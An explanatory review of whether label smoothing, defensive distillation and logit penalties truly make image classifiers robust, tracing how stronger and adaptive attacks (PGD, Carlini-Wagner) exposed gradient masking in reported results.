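# Does robustness from label smoothing and similar regularisers survive stronger attacks?

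## What is claimed, and how an attack tests it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that no person would notice, yet make the classifier put it in a wrong class, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described such inputs as ordinary examples plus a small but deliberately worst-case perturbation, and "adversarial example" still has roughly that meaning.

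The best-established defence is adversarial training. At every step of training, the developer attacks the network as it currently stands and then trains it on the attacked images with their correct labels. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, write the standard version as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(x', y; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L$ for the loss, $y$ for the correct class and $S(x)$ for the set of images into which the attacker may turn $x$. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network, so the developer approximates it by running an attack on every batch. A seven-step attack, a common choice for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, needs seven extra gradient computations for each ordinary one. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing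 and Logit Squeezing*, put the total at 10 to 100 times the cost of standard training. On ImageNet, with its thousand classes of full-sized photographs, Wang and Zhang counted 53 graphics processors in one earlier project and 128 in another.

A substitute that takes less computation would therefore be useful. Shafahi and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether a developer could get the same protection by changing the training targets or penalising the network's outputs, without computing any attacks. They answer mostly yes, provided that the training images also carry random noise. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, claimed that softened targets help in general, against four different attacks, while improving accuracy on ordinary images and without lengthening training. *PixelDefend* (2017) had already listed label smoothing among the known defences and called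 the resulting classifier significantly more robust.

Other experiments had the opposite result. Shafahi and colleagues found that softened targets without the noise made robustness very slightly worse, and *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) cites an earlier ImageNet experiment in which softened targets lowered it by about one percentage point. Differences in how the laboratories attacked their networks are an obvious possible explanation for the conflicting results.

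### Softened targets

In ordinary training the target for a picture is a "one-hot" list of probabilities: 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, where $q_k$ is the target for class $k$ and $p_k$ the predicted probability. With a one-hot target this loss reaches its minimum only if the correct logit exceeds all the others by an infinite amount, so training keeps widening the gap. Szegedy and colleagues considered this a cause of overfitting and overconfidence, and in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) they proposed label smoothing as the remedy. They took a share $\alpha$ of the probability away from the one-hot target and spread it evenly over all $K$ classes, the correct one included:

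$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

On ImageNet they used $\alpha = 0.1$ and gained about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. They wanted better generalisation and did not consider security.

A second convention gives the correct class $1-\delta$ and divides $\delta$ among the $K-1$ wrong classes only, so that each of them receives $\delta/(K-1)$. *PixelDefend* and Wang and Zhang write it this way, while Shafahi and colleagues follow the original. The two describe the same family of targets, with $\delta = \alpha(K-1)/K$, but the same number means different things in each. For ten classes:

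| Setting | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$, over all ten classes | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$, over all ten classes | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| $\delta = 0.75$, over the nine wrong classes | 0.25 | about 0.083 |
| $\delta = 0.9$, over the nine wrong classes | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A smoothing of 0.9 is very heavy in the first convention but still marks the correct class, while in the second it removes all information about the correct class. Many papers write either parameter as $\varepsilon$, which can cause further confusion because $\varepsilon$ also usually denotes the size of an attack.

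What does this do to the logits? Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrote the smoothed loss in terms of the gaps $M_i = z_y - z_i$ between the correct logit and each wrong one:

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\neq y} M_i \;+\; \log\Big(1+\sum_{i \neq y} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

The first term rises as the gaps grow, while the second, the ordinary loss, falls. The two balance when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, which happens when every gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the correct class's target to a wrong class's target. For ten classes, that gap is about 4.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.9$. The logits that Fu and colleagues observed in trained networks fit this well. They ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and from −0.08 to 0.7 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

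However, small gaps between logits do not in themselves protect a network. Dividing every logit by twenty shrinks the gaps twentyfold but leaves the highest-scoring class the same for every possible image, so exactly the same adversarial examples work. Smoothing can make a network harder to fool only by moving the boundaries between classes away from the images. The same is true of two related methods, logit squeezing (a penalty on the size of the logits) and logit pairing (a penalty on the difference between the logits of two inputs).

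### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make, what counts as a successful attack and what the attacker knows.

Most work on these regularisers lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. $S(x)$ then contains every valid image $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some papers instead limit the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. Papers also use different units. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, count pixel values from 0 to 255, so their budget of 76.5 for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits is the same as the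 0.3 given in other papers. For CIFAR-10 they allowed 16, twice the usual budget, so their percentages on that dataset are not comparable with those measured at 8.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. This is harder, so the same network will usually look more robust under a targeted test.

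A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be the full list of scores or just the final decision. This attacker can estimate the gradients from many queries, search for adversarial examples without them, or train a substitute network and attack that instead. Computing adversarial examples on one model and applying them to another is called a transfer attack. It often works because different networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

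### One step and many steps

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and their reasoning leads to a very cheap attack. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel, in which direction a small change raises the loss. If the loss really were linear, the best move within the budget would be to push every pixel the full distance $\varepsilon$ in its own direction. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does that:

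$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single step. If the loss surface curves within the perturbation budget, that step can land on an image the model still classifies correctly, even when an adversarial example lies close by. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* reports that label smoothing of just 0.01 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, whereas accuracy under a many-step attack rose only gradually with the strength of the smoothing. Moving a hundredth of the probability probably curved the loss surface enough to make the single step fail, since so small a change is unlikely to have pushed the class boundaries far from a third of the test images.

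The many-step attack is projected gradient descent, PGD. It starts at some point $x_0$ within the budget and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x_t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_{S(x)}$ moves any point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. (The "descent" in the name is a leftover, since the attacker here climbs the loss.) "We tested with PGD" leaves five things open: the step size, the number of steps, the starting point, the number of restarts and the loss. *MemLoss* (2025) describes one of its tests nearly in full, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 0.01, 40 steps and 5 restarts.

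An attack may start from the original image or from a random point within the budget. A random start can help because the gradient at the original image may be uninformative. A restart is a new run from another point. The tester counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives every run, so further restarts cannot raise the measured accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues ran 10,000 restarts on single images for a network trained with logit pairing, and for some images only a lucky start raised the loss enough.

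Extra steps carry no such guarantee when the step size shrinks as their number grows. Fu and colleagues used steps of $2\varepsilon/k$ for an attack of $k$ steps, so a pixel could travel $2\varepsilon$ in total, once across the allowed range, however many steps the attack took. (The *MemLoss* setting allows travel of nearly thirteen times the budget.) Extra steps then only make the attack follow the local slope more closely. This helps on a smooth loss surface but can hurt on a bumpy one, because small steps climb the nearest bump and stay there, while a large step may clear it.

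Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As the attack went from 10 to 20 to 40 steps, an adversarially trained network's accuracy was 52.3%, 51.2% and 51.1%, roughly as expected if the attack was converging. The accuracy of a network trained with label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.9$ was 64.0%, 74.8% and 73.2%. The nominally stronger 20-step attack therefore missed adversarial examples that the 10-step attack had found. If the tester had kept the step size fixed, continued each run from the same start and saved the best point found, longer runs could not have done worse.

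That leaves the loss. The attacker may climb the cross-entropy, which for a one-hot label is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big)$$

or the margin loss,

$$L_{\mathrm{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded, but cross-entropy doesn't always show whether it has. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ guarantees a wrong answer and one below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a right one. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes. A network that has matched its targets at $\alpha = 0.9$ has a cross-entropy of about 1.66 on ordinary images, so the attack starts in this uncertain range.

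Cross-entropy also has a drawback against very confident networks, because its gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probability minus the target, which shrinks towards zero as the prediction approaches certainty. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Wang and Zhang measured squared gradient lengths as small as $3\times10^{-32}$. The margin loss avoids this problem by skipping the softmax. Heavily smoothed networks are not that confident, and the choice of loss mattered little for them. When Fu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss in the 20-step attack, accuracy went from 74.8% to 74.1%.

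### Why the number is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images for which no allowed change produces a mistake. The classifier must be correct at every point in $S(x)$ for an image to qualify, but an attack tests only a few of those points. A successful attack proves that the image is vulnerable, while a failed attack means either that no adversarial example exists or that the attack missed it. Both kinds of failure are reported as robust, so the accuracy measured under attack is always at least as high as the true robust accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the overstatement may be arbitrarily large.

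Certified methods, unlike attacks, give a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because they prove for particular images that no allowed change can succeed. Mosbach and colleagues describe how, in 2018, these bounds were mostly too low to be useful unless the developer had trained the network specifically to raise them, and the methods did not scale to ImageNet. Such training may also interfere with the defence being tested. For most claims about label smoothing and logit penalties, the only evidence is therefore a set of upper bounds, and the lowest credible one is the one to quote.

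One way to tighten the bound is to run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if they all fail on it. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks that does this. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) reports that label smoothing can make networks more robust, and that negative smoothing, which pushes the targets beyond one-hot, can do so even more. Its evidence came from four attacks, including FGSM and a single-pixel attack. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) ran AutoAttack on face-recognition networks with seven privacy defences, including negative smoothing, and found 0% robust accuracy for every defence at a budget of 0.031. At less than a tenth of that budget, on one of their face datasets, robust accuracy with negative smoothing was lower than with no defence for the larger network (4.8%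 against 12.2%) but slightly higher for the smaller one (21.5% against 19.4%).

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking is often the cause of a loose bound. Adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the network's gradients do not lead an attack to them because they are practically zero or point towards a small local peak. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images for networks trained with logit penalties and found distorted surfaces with many local maxima. A defence can produce such a surface without moving any class boundary farther from the images, and accuracy under standard PGD will still rise.

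Several checks can expose masking. An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the picture with one of another class, so accuracy under an unbounded attack must be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on classifiers for marked ballots, ran this test and found that one iterative attack with cross-entropy loss left a network with 16% accuracy, which showed that the attack was failing. It is also a warning sign if a transfer attack fools the network more often than a white-box attack does, since the white-box attacker can use everything the transfer attacker can, and more. Testers can also increase the number of steps and restarts to see whether accuracy keeps falling. In *MemLoss*, which used adversarially trained networks, accuracy barely changed.

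Gradient-free attacks are another way to check for gradient masking. SPSA, for instance, estimates the slope by evaluating the network at random points near the image. If such an attack beats PGD, that is good evidence of masking, but losing to PGD doesn't rule masking out, because the attack may simply be a poor one. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found SPSA weaker than PGD on all but one type of model and concluded that the others do not mask their gradients. But SPSA also did worse than a single run of well-tuned PGD on Mosbach and colleagues' digit classifier with squeezed logits, and thousands of PGD restarts then removed most of the remaining accuracy.

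A tester who suspects masking needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. PGD with its default settings is not adaptive, even with white-box access, because it uses the network's gradients and ignores everything else about the defence. Adapting it can be as simple as searching over step sizes and numbers of steps and adding many restarts, as Mosbach and colleagues recommend for distorted loss surfaces. An adaptive attack can also use a new algorithm. For label smoothing, Fu and colleagues rewrote each pixel as a function of an unrestricted variable. Every value of that variable keeps the pixel within the budget, so the attack no longer needs the projection step.

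## Softened labels and defensive distillation, 2015 to 2017

Label smoothing drew attention as a defence because of defensive distillation, a more elaborate method that also trains on softened targets. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They adapted it from ordinary distillation, which saves computation by training a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. They kept both networks the same size because they wanted resistance to attack rather than compression.

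### The procedure

The method depends on a softmax with an extra parameter, the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A high temperature pushes the probabilities towards equality, and a low one gives nearly everything to the class with the highest logit. Defensive distillation then takes four steps:

1. The developer trains a first network, the teacher, on the usual one-hot labels, with a high temperature (20 or 100, say) in its softmax.
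2. The teacher's output probabilities for each training image, still at the high temperature, become that image's new label.
3. The developer trains a second network with the same architecture, the student, on these soft labels at the same temperature.
4. When the student goes into use, the developer sets its temperature back to 1.

Soft labels of this kind carry information that label smoothing lacks. A teacher might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, whereas label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability. Papernot and colleagues expected the extra information to keep the student from overfitting its training images. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They argued that this lower sensitivity should survive the return to $T=1$ because training had somehow encoded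 it in the weights, but this was only an intuition, and they said it needed further formal analysis.

### The claimed protection

To test the defence, the researchers used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had published shortly before. JSMA is a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. In each round, it uses the network's derivatives to find the pixels that most favour the target class and sets them to an extreme value, and it repeats this until it has changed at most 112 values. The researchers took 100 images from each dataset and attacked each one nine times, once for each wrong class.

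At $T=100$, the share of successful attacks fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried. They also reported that JSMA now had to change 14.08% of a digit's pixels on average, up from 1.55%. But the attack could change at most 112 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so that average is almost at the limit. It probably reflects mostly failed searches, which makes it weak evidence of how far away the nearest adversarial examples were.

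Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then extended the evaluation to FGSM in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the attack fooled the undefended network 88.03% of the time and the network distilled at $T=100$ less than 1.5% of the time. The original paper's distilled digit classifier, trained at $T=20$, already misclassified 0.95% of unaltered digits, so FGSM may have caused very few additional errors.

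### Label smoothing as a cheaper substitute

Defensive distillation requires two full rounds of training, while fixed soft labels require one. Papernot and colleagues tried fixed soft labels on MNIST, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong one, and JSMA still succeeded 86.00% of the time. They attributed the difference from distillation to the fixed labels' lack of information about which classes resemble each other.

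David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow, who had seen an early version of the distillation paper, tested label smoothing independently and published the work in a 2016 book chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*. They used FGSM, and according to Papernot and colleagues' summary, the smoothed network partially resisted it. To explain the apparent conflict, Papernot's group suggested that smoothing might be enough against a simple attack that needs little computation but not against a more powerful iterative one. The later CIFAR-10 measurements with smoothing of 0.01 fit that explanation. The chapter became the usual citation for label smoothing as a defence, although partial resistance to a single-step attack is weak evidence that it works as a defence.

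### Why early attacks failed on distilled networks

Suppose that a student trained at $T=100$ has learned to give the badly written 7 its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The softmax works on the logits divided by 100, so the logits themselves must differ by

$$100 \times \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 40$$

Once the temperature is back at 1, that gap of 40 is no longer divided before the softmax, and the probability of a 1 drops from 0.4 to about $e^{-40} \approx 4\times10^{-18}$. The softmax has saturated, so the network's output is practically certain even though the digit is as ambiguous as before.

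The cross-entropy gradient for each of these two logits, predicted probability minus target, is therefore about $4\times10^{-18}$ in size. Papernot and colleagues ran their experiments in 32-bit single precision, which can store a number that small but, just below 1, cannot represent differences smaller than about $6\times10^{-8}$. The probability of class 7 is rounded to exactly 1, so subtracting the target of 1 gives zero. The gradient for class 1 is still nonzero at a gap of 40, but it also rounds to zero somewhere between a gap of 87 and one of 104, depending on how the hardware handles the smallest numbers.

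FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a value of $4\times10^{-18}$ moves a pixel as far as a value of 4 does, but an exact zero leaves the pixel unchanged. The version of JSMA that the testers used against distilled networks relied on derivatives of the softmax outputs. The derivative of a class's probability contains that probability as a factor, so it also vanishes for any class to which the network assigns a probability near zero.

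Papernot and colleagues had measured the effect. On 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average gradient of the network distilled at $T=100$ was below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 images for the undefended network. 32-bit floating-point numbers lose precision below about $10^{-38}$. They took the small gradients as evidence that the network had become smoother around the images, which would make it harder to fool. But lowering the temperature from 100 to 1 only rescales the logits, so it can make the gradient vanish without removing any adversarial examples. Any training that leaves a network extremely overconfident carries the same risk, in text classifiers as much as in image classifiers.

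### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke defensive distillation in July 2016, the same month as the FGSM report, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They compared the size of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) in an ordinary digit classifier and in one distilled at $T=100$. The mean was 5.8 in the ordinary classifier and 482 in the distilled one, a ratio of 83, which is close to the 100 that the temperature would suggest. They then modified JSMA to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which undoes the fourth step, and simplified its rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images and changed about 36 pixels on average. Against an undefended network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed about 45 pixels. They cautioned that this comparison was not entirely fair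 because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is less convincing for JSMA as first published. That version took its derivatives from the logits, which do not saturate, yet it also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that it weights all logits equally, so an irrelevant rise in the logit of a class that has little chance of being predicted can stop it from choosing a useful pixel, and they argued that larger logits magnify this flaw. But multiplying every logit by the same factor does not change how JSMA ranks the pixels. Either distillation also changed the relative sizes of the logits' derivatives, or the explanation is incomplete.

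Their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaced JSMA with a new attack that became a standard test. Instead of fixing a perturbation budget, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network choose a target class $t$. The version for the $\ell_2$ norm minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

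The first term keeps the change small. The second is a margin loss for a targeted attack, computed on the logits. With $\kappa = 0$, it reaches zero once the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attacker continue until the target leads by that amount. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attacker finds a suitable value through 20 rounds of binary search, each with up to 10,000 steps of an ordinary optimiser. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker writes each as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and searches over $w$, which can take any value.

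Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on an undefended digit classifier. With randomly chosen targets, the margin on the logits succeeded every time, while the same margin on the softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Saturation was hurting attacks even on ordinary networks, and they explained how for two of the other candidates. For one, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore about 500,000 times too large by the end, and the search overshot.

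They also built versions for two other measures of distance. The $\ell_0$ version, which counts changed pixels, runs the $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly and each time freezes the pixel that contributed least. The $\ell_\infty$ version penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold.

All three versions succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, with and without distillation. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because an attack counted as successful no matter how large a change it needed. The distances are the better evidence. For randomly chosen targets and $T=100$, the mean distances were:

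| Dataset and distance | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, values changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That seems right for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances grew by about 80%. But a mean change of 0.023 is still below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, and these attacks were targeted, so an untargeted attack would have needed a smaller change. The gain is much smaller than a fall in attack success from 87.89% to 5.11% had suggested.

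Their test of the temperature itself was more decisive. They trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100 and repeated both attacks. JSMA's success fell quickly as the temperature rose, as the original paper had reported. The mean distance found by the new $\ell_2$ attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). At least on MNIST, they detected no effect of raising the temperature other than making JSMA fail more often.

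They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an undefended digit classifier, using a large $\kappa$ so that it misclassified them by a wide margin, and then tested them on the distilled network. Nearly all of them transferred once $\kappa$ reached 40. A $\kappa$ of 20 was enough for transfer between two undefended networks, so distillation may have moved the class boundaries somewhat, but not far enough to stop the attack.

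Dividing the logits by $T$ should have restored FGSM's gradient, yet the distilled network still resisted the attack, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. A single-step attack is weak even against an undefended network, where their targeted FGSM reached a randomly chosen class on only 42% of digits. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that much simpler attacks than Carlini and Wagner's also succeed against distillation, including the targeted gradient sign method. This is mathematically plausible, because lowering the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class gives a logit gradient close to 1 when the network is confident in another class, provided that the software computes the loss from the logits and not from probabilities already rounded to zero.

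A 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, described defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues had written in the original paper that it was not clear how an attacker who knew about the defence could exploit that knowledge, but dividing the logits by $T$ was enough to do so.

### Label smoothing does not saturate the softmax

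Gradients rounding to zero does not explain why smoothed networks look robust, because label smoothing keeps the gaps between logits small. The labels that Papernot and colleagues tried are almost the same as those from smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, which gives gaps of about 4.5. At that gap, the gradient for the correct class has a size of about 0.09, some sixteen orders of magnitude larger than at a gap of 40 and too large for a computer to round to zero.

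This also suggests that distillation did better than label smoothing in their comparison because JSMA had almost no usable gradient on the distilled network. It did have one on the smoothed network, where it succeeded 86% of the time. This explanation is simpler than theirs, which was that distillation's labels record which digits look alike. For the same reason, moving an attack from the softmax to the logits should help little against label smoothing, although it was very effective against distillation. The resistance that Warde-Farley and Goodfellow saw under FGSM more likely came from a curved loss surface.

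## Logit pairing and logit squeezing, 2018

Label smoothing keeps the gaps between logits small by changing the training targets. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) penalised the logits directly, without changing the targets. They were mainly trying to make adversarial training work on ImageNet. While running a control experiment for that work, they found two penalties that needed much less computation.

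### The three penalties

Write $f(x)$ for the list of logits that the network computes for image $x$, and $\tilde x$ for the attacked version of $x$. For a batch of $m$ images, adversarial logit pairing minimises

$$J_{\mathrm{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $J_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss used for adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues computed that loss on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, because they got better results that way than by training on attacked images alone. Adversarial training gives a picture of a cat and its attacked version the same label, but the label doesn't link the attacked version to that particular picture. The penalty was meant to supply the link.

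Clean logit pairing computes no attacks. It takes two ordinary images at random, usually from different classes, and pulls their logits together:

$$J_{\mathrm{clean}} + \frac{2\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \big\|f(x_i)-f(x_{i+m/2})\big\|_2^2$$

This is an odd thing to want from a classifier, which has to give different classes different logits. Kannan and colleagues included it only to find out how much of the benefit of adversarial pairing came from the penalty itself. To their surprise, it did well on its own. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising their size, which is logit squeezing. With a squared norm, the loss is

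$$J_{\mathrm{clean}} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\|f(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Simple algebra supports the guess. For two images drawn independently,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(x)-f(x')\big\|_2^2 = 2\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(x)\big\|_2^2 - \big\|\mathbb{E}f(x)\big\|_2^2\Big)$$

Apart from a factor of two, clean pairing is therefore squeezing that does not penalise the average logits over the whole dataset. Both penalties add almost no computation to ordinary training. Kannan and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the training images when using either penalty.

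### The claimed robustness

They tested on MNIST, on ImageNet and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Robust accuracy under white-box attack was:

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | With adversarial pairing | Cheap penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (squeezing) |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (clean pairing) |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 3.9% | 27.9% | not reported |

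On a second ImageNet network, adversarial pairing reached 30.2% and label smoothing 1.6%.

The attacks behind these figures were short. On MNIST, PGD took 40 steps of 0.01 from one random start. On ImageNet, attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so a pixel could move at most 20/255. The allowed range is up to 32/255 wide, and a pixel that started near one end of a range that wide could not reach the other.

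In a control experiment, Kannan and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise and no penalty, which raised MNIST accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%. They took this as a sign that other simple changes to training might also bring robustness. The result looks more worrying now, because it could just as well have meant that their attack was easy to disrupt. They cautioned that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might break the defence.

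### Warning signs of gradient masking

A month earlier, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. The paper lists five kinds of behaviour that should make a tester suspicious:

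- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck at a local peak of the loss.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

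Most of the seven defences masked gradients by design, for example by including a non-differentiable step or making random choices at test time. Logit penalties include no such mechanism, so any masking would have to arise during training, as the network learns a loss surface with misleading gradients.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but many later authors treated it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection, a defence that adds noise of a learned strength inside the network, had shown none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, one version raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under 10-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradient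 over 25 draws of the noise at every step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence. Although any one of the signs is good evidence of masking, the absence of all five is only weak evidence against it. Kannan and colleagues' squeezed digit classifier, for instance, passed the black-box check because its accuracy was higher under a transfer attack (96.8%) than under the white-box one (86.4%).

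### The ImageNet network that fell to 0.6%

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (July 2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation script from the default of 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, with the original perturbation limit of 16/255 and randomly chosen target classes. The network predicted the target class for 98.6% of images and the correct class for 0.6%. Under an untargeted attack, its accuracy was 0.1%.

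An undefended network also had roughly 0% accuracy at that budget, but the attack needed fewer steps to defeat it, so pairing had slowed the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image.

This result does not directly refute the 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted it but replied privately that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. More importantly, as Mosbach and colleagues pointed out, the released network learned to classify from ordinary images only and used attacked images only in the pairing penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding pairing to adversarial training. Still, Kannan and colleagues' only evidence for the 27.9% came from attacks of at most 10 steps,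 and the result for the released network shows how misleading such a short test can be.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticised Kannan and colleagues for training against targeted attacks. Kannan and colleagues had cited advice from Athalye and colleagues that targeted attacks are more meaningful on ImageNet, where an untargeted attacker may only turn one breed of dog into another. But that advice was for evaluating attacks, not for defending against them, and training against a single chosen class no longer approximates the inner maximum in adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with mixed results. When half of each training batch was attacked, accuracy under attack was 17.9% with untargeted training attacks and 9.4% with targeted ones. When every training image was attacked, it was 12.5% with untargeted attacks and 16.3%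 with targeted ones, but the network trained on untargeted attacks then classified only 19.6% of unaltered images correctly.

The 3.9% baseline was also weak. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained an ImageNet network only on attacked images, using a 30-step attack and no pairing penalty. It kept 49.7% accuracy under 10-step PGD at the same budget. This suggests that Kannan and colleagues' adversarial training was much weaker than it could have been, which makes the sevenfold gain over it a poor measure of what pairing adds. Xie and colleagues noted that the two projects used different networks and implementations, so the gap between 27.9% and 49.7% doesn't show that pairing is harmful.

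### More steps and more restarts

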